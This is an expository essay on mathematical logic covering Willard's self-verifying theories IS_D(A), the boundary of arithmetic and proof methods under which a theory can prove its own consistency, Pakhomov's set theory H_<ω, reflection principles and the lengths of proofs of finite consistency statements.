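Writing the Group-3 axiom takes some technical skill, but Willard says the hardest part was showing that adding it does not introduce an inconsistency. His main theorem is that if all of A's axioms are true of the natural numbers, then IS_D(A) is consistent, where D is either the tableau method or Tab-1. He calls this property consistency preservation.

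The proof is by contradiction, and its central idea is that a short proof can only involve fairly small numbers. The 2011 paper has the clearest version. The example below uses sample numbers to show how the argument works for plain tableaux.

Suppose IS_D(A) is inconsistent. Then some Π1 sentence, "every v has P", and its negation both have proofs. Of all such pairs of proofs, choose one whose largest code is as small as possible, and suppose this code has 1,001 binary digits. The axioms in Groups 0, 1 and 2 are all true, because A's theorems are. The Group-3 axiom is false, since the pair is a counterexample. But it has no smaller counterexample, so it is true when we consider only numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

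Willard requires proofs to be coded with at least five binary digits for each function symbol. Each of the two proofs therefore contains at most 200 function symbols. Each of the eight functions can at most double its largest input, so the numbers in a proof can be at most 2²⁰⁰ times as large as those it started with.

1. The proof of "every v has P" starts from the negation, "some v does not have P", and introduces a name u for such a number. Suppose there really is a number below 2⁵⁰⁰ without P, and let u stand for it.
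2. Every number mentioned in the tableau is then at most 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁷⁰⁰. All the axioms are true in this range. So whenever the tree splits, at least one side is true, and by following the true sides we get a branch with no false sentence on it.
3. In a finished tableau, every branch contains a sentence and its negation, and one of these must be false. So there is no such u, and every number below 2⁵⁰⁰ has P.
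4. The proof of the negation starts from "every v has P". It introduces no large number to begin with, so it can only build up from 0 and 1, and everything it mentions is at most 2²⁰⁰. If every number in this range had P, this tableau would also have a branch with no false sentence. So some number up to 2²⁰⁰ does not have P.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the pair of proofs cannot exist.

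The same reasoning works for any other size of code. It depends on addition being the fastest way to make numbers larger, and it fails if the theory also proves that any two numbers have a product, because repeated multiplication can make numbers grow faster than the length of the proof. For the weaker axiom of 1993, Willard used a single proof instead of a pair. He supposed that 0 = 1 had a tableau proof, took the one with the smallest code, and showed that there would have to be another with an even smaller code.

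The theorem's proof uses only the truth of A's Π1 theorems, and Willard assumes only this in the 2011 paper. Any consistent theory that can do basic calculation meets this condition, even the "self-hating" theory U, which consists of PA and the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. That axiom is a Σ1 sentence, so Group-2 does not import it. If PA is consistent, so is IS_D(U). IS_D(U) even proves that U is consistent, although U itself proves that U is inconsistent.

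Willard proved his theorem with much stronger methods than IS_D(A) has. He notes that PA can prove the conditional statement "if A is consistent, then so is IS_D(A)". But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so when A is PA, the conditional does not let PA prove that IS_D(PA) is consistent. The theorem therefore gives a reason to believe that IS_D(PA) is consistent only to people who already believe that PA is.

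### A version with finitely many axioms

Group-2 contains infinitely many axioms, one for each Π1 sentence. A computer can handle this by generating each axiom when it needs it, and PA has infinitely many axioms too. But Willard wanted to get closer to Hilbert's hope that finite systems could establish their own consistency, so in his 2011 and 2013 papers he replaced Group-2 with a single axiom.

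The obvious candidate is "every Π1 sentence that A proves is true". To write this as one sentence of arithmetic, we need a formula that expresses truth. Tarski showed that no formula can do this for all sentences, but some formulas can for Π1 sentences. Willard uses a formula Test(t, x), which a bounded computation can check for any particular t and x. A Π1 sentence with code t is true exactly when Test(t, x) holds for every x.

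One of his examples is the formula "x does not code a proof of the negation of Ψ from the basic axioms", where the basic axioms are true and strong enough for calculation. If Ψ is false, it has a counterexample, so the basic axioms refute it and some x fails the test. If Ψ is true, true axioms cannot refute it, so every x passes. The new axiom then reads:

"For all t, q and x, if t codes a Π1 sentence and q codes a proof of it in A, then Test(t, x)."

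The consistency-preservation theorem still holds, but when PA proves a Π1 sentence Ψ, the finite system proves only that every x passes the test for Ψ, a statement Willard calls a "kernel image" of Ψ. For the law about the order of multiplication, it would prove that no number codes a refutation of the law from the basic axioms. A mathematician can conclude from this that the law is true, since the basic axioms refute every false Π1 sentence, but the finite system may be unable to take this last step. In the 2011 paper, Willard traces the difficulty to sentences with a long series of bounded quantifiers ("for every v up to x there is a w up to v such that…"). One axiom of fixed length often cannot handle all of them.

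There are ways to lessen this drawback. The 2013 paper suggests including several versions of the axiom, each with a different Test formula, and any other true Π1 sentences a software engineer expects to need. The 2011 paper shows more precisely that, for any number k chosen in advance, finitely many extra axioms let the system prove, in their original form, all of A's Π1 theorems with at most k quantifiers. Few theorems of interest have many quantifiers, so this approach looks like the better choice in practice.

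### How much of its own soundness the theory can prove

If A's Π1 theorems are true, then all the axioms of IS_D(A) are true, including the one about its own consistency. Everything the theory proves is then true, so it is sound and not just consistent. The next question is how much of its own soundness it can prove. The reflection principle "if Φ has a proof in this theory, then Φ" states soundness for a single sentence Φ.

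Willard shows that IS_D(A) has an extension that proves this principle under Tab-1 for every Σ1 sentence. PA cannot do the same, because the case where Φ is 0 = 1 would be Con(PA). The result is of some interest for theorem provers, since "this program eventually halts" is a Σ1 sentence. The theory U proves a false sentence of this kind, that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. Willard's extended theory can prove that it makes no such mistakes. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because it builds on the 2001 paper, where Willard obtained the principles by adding more self-referential axioms.

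Willard proved that no consistent theory with PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division can prove the full principle for all Π1 sentences, even if the theory is too weak to prove that every number has a successor. As with PA, the obstacle is the Gödel sentence G.

Willard found two ways of getting close to full reflection. One is to restrict the conclusion to numbers he calls "tangible", meaning numbers u for which there is some x with u < √x. When the extended theory has a proof of "every u has P", it can infer that every tangible u has P. Every number is in fact tangible, because x can be any number larger than u². But the theory does not prove that every number has a square, so within the theory the principle is weaker than full reflection. The restricted principle also covers Π2 sentences.

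His other method replaces the conclusion with a translation. For every Π1 sentence Ψ, a theory with the Level-1 axiom can prove that if Ψ has a proof, then the basic axioms do not refute Ψ. If Ψ has a proof, then by the Group-3 axiom its negation has none, even from the basic axioms alone. The translation is true exactly when Ψ is, but the theory cannot always prove that they are equivalent, so it avoids the contradiction that G would otherwise cause.

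Willard calls the translated principle "very unexpected" and suggests that it clears up some of the mystery around Gödel's theorem. That seems generous, since the principle follows easily from the consistency axiom and implies only that what the theory proves will not be refuted. The restricted principle is more informative, because the theory can use it to infer that its Π1 theorems hold for a large class of numbers.

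### When to stop searching

Willard also claims that the 2005 axiom is useful in practice. Once a prover has found a proof of a Π1 or Σ1 sentence Φ, the theory it works in can prove that there is no proof of the negation of Φ, so the prover can stop searching for one. He thinks this is "very helpful" from an engineer's point of view, because it lets the prover imitate a piece of common sense.

PA cannot make this inference. It never proves that a given sentence is unprovable in PA, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The 1993 axiom is not enough either, at least not directly, because it rules out only proofs of 0 = 1.

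But the inference saves hardly any time. Suppose a prover divides its time equally between looking for a proof of Φ and looking for a proof of its negation, and finds a proof of Φ after an hour. The axiom cannot save the half hour already spent on the negation, because it applies only once the proof of Φ exists. It saves only the time the prover would have spent on the negation after that. A prover for PA can avoid spending this time too, because its programmer can tell it to stop when it finds either proof. The prover can follow this instruction without proving anything about consistency.

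Stopping is also no safer in Willard's theory than in PA. IS_D(PA) is consistent exactly when PA is. If both are consistent, neither prover misses anything by stopping, and if both are inconsistent, either prover may stop just before finding a contradiction. The axiom could help a machine that gives up a search only when it can prove that the search is hopeless. Such a machine would get stuck using PA but not using IS_D(PA). But this would be an odd way to build a prover, and Willard does not estimate the benefit.

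This small benefit comes with a drawback, because working without general lemmas can make proofs enormously longer. Group-2 partly gets around this by letting the prover search for a proof in PA, using any lemmas, and then use the code of that proof to import the theorem. The prover still has to write out the check that the code is correct, using only the methods that IS_D(PA) allows, and this check may be very long. Willard, who also worked on database algorithms, considered running his system on a computer. In the reference list of the 1993 paper, he pointed to one of his own algorithms as a possible help, but added that much "further optimization will clearly be greatly needed".

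## How much a theory must give up to verify its own consistency

Willard's IS_D(A) can state its own consistency without becoming inconsistent because it gives up total multiplication and the free use of lemmas. Other theories that prove their own consistency give up something else. Logicians now know fairly precisely which combinations of arithmetic and proof method are possible.

### The boundary

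The table sorts theories by which operations they prove total, and each row includes the operations of the rows above it. "Yes" means some consistent theory proves at least the row's operations total and proves that the method at the top of the column derives no contradiction from the theory's own axioms. "No" means a theorem rules this out for consistent theories that meet mild conditions.

| Operations proved total | Tableau | Tab-1 | Tab-2 | Hilbert-style |
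|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Probably yes | Yes (Willard; Pakhomov) |
| Successor | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No (Pudlák; Solovay) |
| Addition | Yes (Willard) | Yes (Willard) | No (Willard) | No |
| Multiplication | No (Adamowicz and Zbierski; Willard) | No | No | No |

Most entries without names follow from their neighbours. For example, a theory that proves addition total also proves successor total, and a single tableau counts as a Tab-1 proof. One entry is "probably yes" because Hilbert-style rules are at least as strong as Tab-2. Another is unclear because Willard's negative theorem about Tab-2 assumes total addition.

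The main negative result, which Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985, is that no consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic (Q), roughly PA without induction, can prove its own Hilbert-style consistency. Robert Solovay found that the result holds for theories with even less arithmetic, and told Willard privately in 1994. *A generalization of the second incompleteness theorem and some exceptions to it* (Willard 2006) describes Solovay's result. The theory has to prove that every number has a successor, that 0 is not a successor, and that different numbers have different successors. Addition and multiplication need only be relations that obey the usual laws, such as x + y = y + x.

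Willard showed that most theories with total multiplication cannot prove their own tableau consistency. He strengthened the first result in this direction, which Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski obtained in 2001 for Herbrand proofs. A Herbrand proof lists finitely many instances of the axioms and the negated goal that contradict each other by propositional logic alone.

The last row has an exception if the proof method is inefficient enough. Leszek Kołodziejczyk pointed out to Willard that Herbrand proofs can be exponentially less efficient than tableaux, and Willard then built a theory with a symbol for multiplication that proves its own Herbrand consistency. Its axioms are unusual, and standard theories such as IΔ0 cannot do the same. IΔ0 is PA with induction only for properties that a bounded computation can check. *Separating Bounded Arithmetics by Herbrand Consistency* (2010) shows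 that IΔ0 cannot prove its own Herbrand consistency, even with the addition of a series of functions that grow faster than multiplication.

### Doubling and squaring

Willard explains the difference between addition and multiplication with two sequences that both start at 2. The first doubles at each step (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), so its nth term, counting from n = 0, is 2^(n+1). The second squares at each step (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536), so its nth term is 2^(2^n). A theory with total addition can prove in about n short lines that the nth term of the first sequence exists. A theory with total multiplication can do the same for the second.

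Suppose each of these lines takes 50 binary digits to code. The ten lines that define the squaring sequence up to n = 9 take 500 digits, and the number they define, 2^512, has 513 digits, so it is long enough to code its own definition. Ten lines of doubling also take 500 digits but reach only 1,024, which has 11 digits.

Gödel's argument needs numbers that outgrow their definitions in this way. One step, condition P3, is that if A has a proof, there is also a proof that A has a proof. The second proof must contain a name for the first and a line-by-line check of it, so it is much longer. If the first has a code of 1,000 binary digits, the code of the second might need a million. Repeated squaring gets from a 1,000-digit binary number to a million-digit one in about ten steps, while repeated doubling takes 999,000. So when addition is the fastest operation available, a short proof cannot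 establish that the second proof exists. This is only the intuition, and proving the full negative theorem for tableaux takes much more work.

Willard suggests that the squaring sequence may be somewhat artificial, because writing out its nth term would take more binary digits than there are atoms in the universe "if simply n > 100". But the nth term has about 2^n binary digits, and 2^100 is only about 1.3 × 10³⁰. On the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, 2^n first exceeds the number of atoms at n = 266, since 2^265 is about 5.9 × 10⁷⁹ and 2^266 is about 1.2 × 10⁸⁰.

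Correcting the figure does not affect his point that an engineer may not need a theory that can prove such numbers exist. But an engineer who ignores numbers of that size can also ignore proofs of that size. Con(T) covers every proof, however long, while the engineer needs only a much weaker guarantee, that no proof short enough to fit into the universe ends in a contradiction. So the argument for giving up total multiplication also makes the consistency statement less valuable.

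### How lemmas replace arithmetic

Lemmas can also make numbers grow quickly, which is why the table has more negative results towards the right. Willard's theorem about Tab-2 shows how this works. Let Gᵢ be the operation that multiplies a number by 2^(2^i), so G₀ multiplies by 2, G₁ by 4, G₂ by 16 and G₃ by 256. Applying Gᵢ twice is the same as applying Gᵢ₊₁ once, so once a theory has proved that Gᵢ is total, it can prove that Gᵢ₊₁ is total in only a few more lines.

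The theory can start from doubling, prove G₁ total, use that as a lemma for G₂, and so on. After about n short proofs it has shown that 2^(2^n) exists, without assuming that multiplication is total. Each lemma has the form "for every v there is a w", so it is a Π2 sentence, which Tab-2 allows as a lemma but Tab-1 does not.

With unrestricted lemmas, even addition is unnecessary. Call a number x *addable* if y + x exists for every number y. Suppose a theory proves that every number has a successor, but not that every two numbers have a sum. It can still prove the following:

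- 0 is addable, because y + 0 is y.
- If x is addable, so is x + 1, because y + (x + 1) is the successor of y + x.
- If x and z are addable, so is x + z, because y + (x + z) is (y + x) + z.

Without induction, the theory cannot prove from the first two facts that every number is addable. But the third fact implies that the sum of any two addable numbers is addable, so addition is total within this class. The same method works for multiplication, using the class of addable numbers x for which y × x exists and is addable whenever y is addable. The product of any two numbers in this class is also in it. Repeating the method gives smaller classes with even faster-growing operations.

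Solovay invented this technique of shrinking the class, and Pudlák used it to prove his theorem. Visser gives a modern version of the argument in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (2026). If the class is shrunk far enough, all the axioms of a theory called S¹₂ hold in it, and the smaller class is still definable in Q. Samuel Buss designed S¹₂ to describe computations that run in polynomial time, and Gödel's reasoning works in it directly. Suppose Q proves that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Q. Then no number in the smaller class codes one either. So Q proves that both the axioms of S¹₂ and the statement that Q is consistent hold in that class, and by Gödel's argument Q is inconsistent.

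The construction fails if a theory allows a largest number, because the second fact about addable numbers assumes that y + x always has a successor. It also needs lemmas that are too complex for Tab-1 to reuse. "x is addable" is already a Π2 formula, and the statements about the smaller classes are more complex still. Willard's theory can therefore have total addition and still avoid the construction.

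### Do weak theories talk about consistency at all?

In 1976, before Pudlák's method existed, Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved in a very different way that Q does not prove its own consistency. They describe a non-standard model of a theory slightly stronger than Q, in which there is a "proof" of a contradiction, ⊥, from the axiom ⊥ → ⊥. This "proof" starts with an endless series of copies of the axiom and finishes with an endless series of copies of ⊥. Every ⊥ follows by modus ponens from the axiom and an earlier ⊥, and there is no first ⊥. PA can rule out such a proof by using induction to find the first ⊥, but the weaker theory has no induction.

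The logician Georg Kreisel thought results like this had no philosophical interest. Q cannot even prove that x + y = y + x, or simple facts about proofs. So in his view, the sentence that expresses Q's consistency in PA does not express it in Q. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this in print and presented their theorem as a technical challenge.

If Kreisel was right, his objection also threatens the positive results in the table, because a weak theory that proves Con(T) might not be proving anything about consistency. Visser argues that Kreisel was wrong. Con(T) is about the natural numbers, and there is no reason why its meaning should change with the theory used to prove it. Mathematicians often ask whether they can prove a theorem without the axiom of choice, and they take the theorem to mean the same thing with or without the axiom.

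Visser's reply is persuasive. Even without it, Willard's theories are in a better position than Q, because IS_D(PA) proves all of PA's Π1 theorems, including many general facts about proofs. It mainly fails to prove statements of the form "if these proofs exist, so does this longer one".

### Excluded middle as an axiom

The boundary between the columns can depend on details that make no difference elsewhere in logic. By the law of excluded middle, φ or ¬φ holds for every sentence φ. A tableau proves any instance in a few lines, because the negation of "φ or ¬φ" breaks up into ¬φ and ¬¬φ, which contradict each other. Making every instance an axiom therefore adds no theorems. Willard calls the tableau method with these added axioms Xtab. In 2020 he showed that IS_D(A) is inconsistent when D is Xtab, provided A proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication.

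The reason is that excluded middle restores modus ponens. Suppose there are tableau proofs of L and of L → M. To combine them into a proof of M:

1. Start the tree with ¬M, as usual.
2. Below it, write the axiom "L or ¬L".
3. Split the tree into a branch with L and a branch with ¬L.
4. Under ¬L, copy the proof of L, which refutes ¬L. Under L, copy the proof of L → M, which refutes the combination of L and ¬M.

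Every branch closes, and the new proof is only slightly longer than the two old ones combined, while a plain tableau for M might be longer by a tower of exponentials. Xtab is therefore about as efficient as a Hilbert-style method, and Solovay's theorem applies to it.

Instances of excluded middle prove nothing new, so adding them as axioms does not by itself make a theory inconsistent. If PA's Π1 theorems are true, IS_D(PA) with plain tableaux is consistent, and it stays consistent when a user adds every instance of excluded middle but leaves its other axioms alone. For the same reason, no Hilbert-style proof derives a contradiction from it. But the theory can prove only that *tableaux* derive none. The theory becomes inconsistent when its consistency axiom is changed to cover Xtab proofs too.

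*About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) shows that the consistency axiom can cover proofs that use the law of excluded middle for any property a bounded computation can check. A prover could then split into the cases "this number is prime" and "this number is not prime" without first working out which is true. The result holds because "for every x, either x has this property or it does not" is a true Π1 sentence, and Willard's consistency theorem already lets the user add any true Π1 sentences. If the axiom covers proofs that use the law for Π2 sentences, the theory becomes inconsistent. For Π1 sentences, which lie between these two cases, Willard conjectured in 2020 that the theory stays consistent but had not proved it.

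Willard states the same pair of results for resolution, the method behind many automatic provers. A resolution prover rewrites the axioms and the negated goal as clauses of the form "A or B or C", then repeatedly combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction. For example, from "A or B" and "not A or C" it infers "B or C". IS_D(A) remains consistent when D is plain resolution, but not when D is resolution with all instances of excluded middle as axioms. So a theory with weak enough arithmetic can assert its own consistency under plain resolution and remain consistent.

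### Multiplication that loses digits

A theory can prove that some versions of multiplication are total and still prove its own tableau consistency. Willard (2006), in *On the available partial respects in which an axiomatization*, finds that theories of floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for real numbers, can prove their own cut-free consistency in a stronger sense than theories of whole numbers can. Cut-free consistency means that no proof without the cut rule reaches a contradiction.

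A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent. To multiply two of them, a computer multiplies the leading digits, rounds the result and adds the exponents. Repeatedly squaring 2 still gives 2^(2^n) after n steps, but the exponent, 2^n, takes only n + 1 binary digits to store, so the number's code grows as slowly as in the doubling sequence. Willard concludes that a theory can prove this operation total even if the exponents have no upper limit.

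A similar trick works for exact multiplication of whole numbers. The product of 13 and 11 is 143, or 10001111 in binary. The left half of this string is 1000, or 8, and the right half is 1111, or 15. Willard shows that his theory can prove that both halves exist for any two numbers. Many processors also return a product as two separate strings of digits. The theory cannot prove that a single number combining both halves always exists, so it cannot prove that a number can be squared repeatedly.

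The theory can even prove that ordinary products exist for numbers up to any fixed size. For example, it proves that any two numbers of up to 64 binary digits have a product of up to 128 digits. Willard argues that this is enough for many practical purposes, and he is surely right about calculation. This is less clear for a theorem prover, whose users want general results without having to choose a maximum size for every number in advance.

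### Why PA gains nothing from a slower method

Restricting the proof method to tableaux does not enable PA to prove its own consistency. PA can prove cut elimination, and with it that its tableau consistency and its Hilbert-style consistency are equivalent, so it can prove neither.

Cut elimination can be proved in a theory far weaker than PA. Elementary arithmetic (EA) proves that 2^x exists for every x, and has induction only for properties that a bounded computation can check. *Superexponentiation* produces towers such as 2^(2^(2^x)) of any given height, and EA does not prove that this function is total. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) states that, over EA, the cut-elimination theorem is equivalent to the totality of superexponentiation.

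Changing the proof method therefore doesn't help a theory that proves superexponentiation total. Weaker theories, such as EA, may be unable to prove that the two kinds of consistency are equivalent. EA still can't prove either kind for itself, because it has total multiplication and satisfies the conditions of the negative theorems. Restricting the proof method helps only if the theory also gives up total multiplication, at least for the methods in the table.

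### A set theory that derives its own consistency

The top right corner of the table contains theories that keep ordinary Hilbert-style proofs but do not prove that every number has a successor. Willard built some of these with another self-referential consistency axiom. He has also proposed one with an unusual function, θ, that would let it generate all the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on without proving successor total. This proposal depends on a conjecture he has not proved.

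Pakhomov found a theory in the same corner whose axioms do not mention proofs or consistency. It is about sets, and it builds on a picture in which sets come in levels. Level 0 is empty. Each later level contains all the sets whose members come from the level before. So level 1 contains only the empty set, level 2 contains 2 sets, level 3 contains 4, level 4 contains 16, and level 5 contains 65,536. The basic theory, H, has three kinds of axiom:

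- **Extensionality.** Sets with the same members are equal.
- **Separation.** For any set x and any property that the language can express, there is a set of exactly those members of x that have the property.
- **Levels.** For every set x there is a set V̄(x), the first level that includes all the members of x.

The full theory, H_<ω, adds, for each natural number, an axiom stating that the number exists. Here each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is the empty set and 3 is {0, 1, 2}.

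Most set theories have axioms for building larger sets from smaller ones, such as the set of all subsets of x, but H has almost none. Its axioms would all be true even if the only sets were those in level 4, for example. Level 4 contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 but not 4, so 3 has no successor there. H_<ω has a separate axiom for each particular number, stating that that number exists, but it cannot prove that every number has a successor.

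This weakness makes the consistency proof possible. Any proof in H_<ω is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the axioms about numbers. If the largest number in those axioms is 3, then all the proof's axioms are true in level 4. Everything that follows from them by Hilbert-style rules is also true in level 4, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any other proof, with a higher level if necessary.

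H can express this argument because whenever a number exists in H, large sets exist too. The code of a proof is a number p, numbers are sets, and V̄(p) is level p. Since p is larger than any number whose existence the proof assumes, level p contains all of those numbers. So for any possible proof of a contradiction, H already has a finite structure that shows the proof cannot work.

Pakhomov proves a version of the argument in EA, though he says it could be written out directly in H. Level p has as many members as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on p, and EA cannot prove that such a tower exists for every p. But EA can prove that if the tower exists, then p does not code a proof of a contradiction in H_<ω. He then shows that the numbers in H behave much like the numbers p for which the tower exists, so H can prove the consistency statement unconditionally. H does not need the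 axioms about individual numbers for this. The result does not depend much on how one codes proofs.

It also fits the boundary that other logicians have drawn. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that the second theorem holds for every consistent theory that interprets Q, meaning that it can translate Q's sentences into its own language so that Q's axioms become theorems. H_<ω interprets only a weaker arithmetic called R, which has separate axioms for individual sums and products, such as 2 + 3 = 5, but no general laws. R probably does not prove its own consistency. Pakhomov did not expect it to, and Visser notes that Bezboruah and Shepherdson's theorem confirms this for one way of coding proofs. So weak enough arithmetic is not sufficient, and the theory must also be able to carry out an argument for its consistency or have an axiom that supplies the conclusion.

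### Asserting consistency and deriving it

Willard's theory takes its own consistency as an axiom, while Pakhomov's derives its own consistency. Willard lists the axiom as one of three drawbacks, along with the missing multiplication and the inefficient tableaux. He explains that he never meant the theory to prove its consistency in a demanding sense. He wanted a theory that could safely assume its consistency, which most theories cannot do.

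That is a fair description of what he achieved, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know why a theory is consistent. Pakhomov's derivation shows that H_<ω is consistent because any finite part of it is true of some finite collection of sets. Willard's axiom gives no such explanation, so a reader has to look for one in his separate consistency theorem. Pakhomov's derivation would not convince someone who doubted the axioms of H, but they are so modest that few people would.

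Willard's theory is far more useful for mathematics, however. H_<ω cannot prove the theorem that there is no largest prime, because any proof in it uses only axioms that are true in some finite level, and in level 4, for example, the largest prime is 3. IS_D(PA) can prove the theorem through Bertrand's postulate, which says that for every x above 0 there is a prime greater than x and no greater than x + x. PA proves the postulate, and the bound x + x makes it a Π1 sentence, so Willard's theory proves it too.

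Pakhomov also mentions two exotic systems. One, due to Karl-Georg Niebergall, contains all of PA and proves a natural statement of its own consistency, but no computer program can list its theorems, so it is of no use to a theorem prover. The other, by Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov, escapes an abstract version of the second theorem by dropping contraction, the rule that lets a proof use the same assumption more than once. Dropping contraction would mean giving up the logic that nearly all mathematicians use.

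### Where working provers stand

Provers in everyday use are far from the permitted side. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, in which people write proofs for a computer to check, let users apply any lemma they have already proved. They also readily prove multiplication total, because users define it by recursion and the system confirms that the definition gives a value for every input. That puts them in the bottom right corner of the table. Switching to tableaux would not help them, because they also prove superexponentiation total.

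Automatic provers based on resolution look more promising, since Willard's results allow plain resolution. But the choice of axioms matters too. In ordinary first-order logic, every function symbol stands for a total function, one that has a value for all inputs. If a user gives the prover axioms with a function symbol for multiplication, the theory proves multiplication total in one step. To avoid this, the user would have to write all of arithmetic with multiplication as a relation, as Willard does.

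Someone could build a prover like that, but it would be bad at much of what people use provers for. "This program halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence, and software engineers prove such statements about small programs to reuse them in proofs about larger ones. A Tab-1 prover could not use them as lemmas. It would have to repeat the argument each time, and in many cases it could not prove the statement at all, because the number encoding a program's run can be much larger than any number addition can reach from the input. A prover based on H_<ω could reuse any lemma, but it could not prove that adding one to a number always gives another number. For nearly every user, either restriction would outweigh the benefit of a consistency theorem.

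## Strong theories that prove their finite parts consistent

PA proves multiplication total and lets a proof use any lemma, so it cannot prove Con(PA). But any one proof in PA uses only finitely many of PA's axioms. Andrzej Mostowski's reflexivity theorem, from 1952, states that for each number n, PA proves Con(PA↾n), where PA↾n is the theory whose axioms are the first n axioms of PA. A prover working in PA can therefore prove, at least in principle, that the first trillion axioms never lead to a contradiction.

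### A small case: Robinson arithmetic

Robinson arithmetic (Q) has seven axioms, which hold for all x and y:

1. x′ ≠ 0
2. If x′ = y′, then x = y
3. x = 0, or there is a z with x = z′
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + y′ = (x + y)′
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × y′ = (x × y) + x

Q cannot prove its own consistency, but PA can prove that Q is consistent. All seven axioms of Q are theorems of PA, which proves the third by induction.

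PA also proves cut elimination, so it only has to rule out a tableau proof of 0 = 1. Such a tableau starts with the seven axioms and 0 ≠ 1. Everything further down is a piece of one of these sentences, with terms such as 0′ + 0′ in place of the variables. PA can define truth for these pieces. An equation is true if both sides have the same value, so 0′ + 0′ = 0′′ is true because both sides equal 2. PA defines truth for the few other forms, such as "t = 0, or there is a z with t = z′", in terms of the truth of equations.

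PA then proves, by induction on the number of steps, that the tree always has a branch containing only true sentences:

- At the start, the axioms and 0 ≠ 1 are all true.
- If a sentence about all numbers is true, so is each case of it that the tableau infers.
- If the tableau applies axiom 3 to a term with the value 5 and introduces a name u for the z, let u stand for 4.
- If the tree splits, at least one side is true, and the branch continues on that side.

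This branch never closes, so no tableau proves 0 = 1 from Q, and by cut elimination no Hilbert-style proof does either.

### Truth definitions for larger parts

PA's induction axioms can be far more complex than the axioms of Q. Logicians measure this complexity by counting alternations between the quantifiers "there is" and "for every". A Σk sentence has k alternating groups of quantifiers, starting with "there is", and a Πk sentence is the same but starts with "for every".

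For each k, PA has a formula Tr_k that defines truth for Σk sentences, and PA proves Tr_k(A) ↔ A for every Σk sentence A. We build these formulas in stages, using Tr_k to define truth for Σk+1 sentences. A Σk+1 sentence has the form "there is a v such that B(v)", where B is Πk. The negation of B is Σk, so Tr_k covers it, and the sentence is true if, for some number n, Tr_k does not hold of the negation of B(n). Given a finite set of axioms, we choose a k large enough to cover them and all their pieces, and the proof then works as it did for Q.

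Each stage adds a quantifier to the formula, so no stage covers every sentence, and by Tarski's theorem no other formula does either. The diagonal lemma still yields a sentence L equivalent to ¬Tr_k(L), but this causes no contradiction, because L is a Πk sentence and Tr_k only has to be correct for Σk sentences. Tr_{k+1} is correct for L, but the lemma yields a similar sentence for Tr_{k+1} one level up.

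Artemov (2025) points out in *Non-Compact Proofs* that the proofs also need more induction as the finite part grows. The induction along the tableau concerns a property that contains Tr_k, so it can be more complex than any induction axiom in the finite part. PA has to use axioms outside the finite part because, by Gödel's theorem, a consistent part with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. For the same reason, if PA is consistent, no finite set of its axioms implies all the others.

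Someone who trusts only the first thousand axioms of PA will not accept PA's proof that they are consistent, because the proof uses an axiom that is not among them. Someone who trusts all of PA learns nothing new about whether those thousand are consistent. PA can even prove the general statement "for every n, PA proves Con(PA↾n)", which Artemov develops into what he regards as a proof of PA's consistency. But PA cannot prove "for every n, PA↾n is consistent", since that is equivalent to Con(PA).

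### Reflection on a particular proof

PA also proves a limited form of reflection. For each number m and each sentence A, PA proves "if m codes a proof of A, then A", a principle called explicit reflection. According to Artemov, Gödel noticed this in a 1938 lecture first published in 1995.

The argument has two cases. If m codes a proof of A, then PA proves A, and the conditional follows. If m does not, PA proves this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false. For example, PA proves by calculation that 2²⁴³⁰ × 3¹¹⁹⁰⁷⁰ does not code a proof, so it proves that if this number codes a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

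The general principle □A → A replaces the particular number with "some number", which leaves no specific number to calculate with. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove □A → A when A is the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem. No number codes a PA proof of that theorem, so PA proves each instance of explicit reflection for A by checking that the given number does not code one. To prove □A → A, PA would have to cover all numbers at once.

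Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that even a weak theory can prove that every instance of explicit reflection is provable. This does not establish that every instance is true, because inferring their truth from their provability is itself a use of general reflection.

Explicit reflection does little to help a user decide whether to trust a prover. When m codes a proof of A, the proof of the conditional contains that proof. An inconsistent theory satisfies the principle in the same way, even when m codes a proof of 0 = 1.

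### Contradictions with short proofs

A user may care only about proofs that a machine could find. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1 that is at most n bits long, when proofs are written in binary. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, n) for any particular n by checking every string of up to n bits. But there are about 2ⁿ such strings, so the resulting proof is too long to be practical even for modest n.

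Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what he and Friedman found:

- **Lower bound.** For every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic, there is an ε above 0 such that every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols.
- **Upper bound.** For a wide class of theories, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the shortest proof has at most p(n) symbols for some polynomial p.
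- **Sharper bounds.** Suppose T has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, and its proofs may introduce a name c for an object once they have shown that a suitable object exists. Then the shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and at most about n, up to constant factors.

The upper bound comes from partial truth definitions. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so a single truth definition covers every line. T can prove that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, so 0 = 1 cannot be the last line. This argument covers all the strings at once, and its length depends mainly on the size of the truth definition. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution*, a 2025 paper, cites a result of Pudlák's that a polynomial-time program can write out these consistency proofs.

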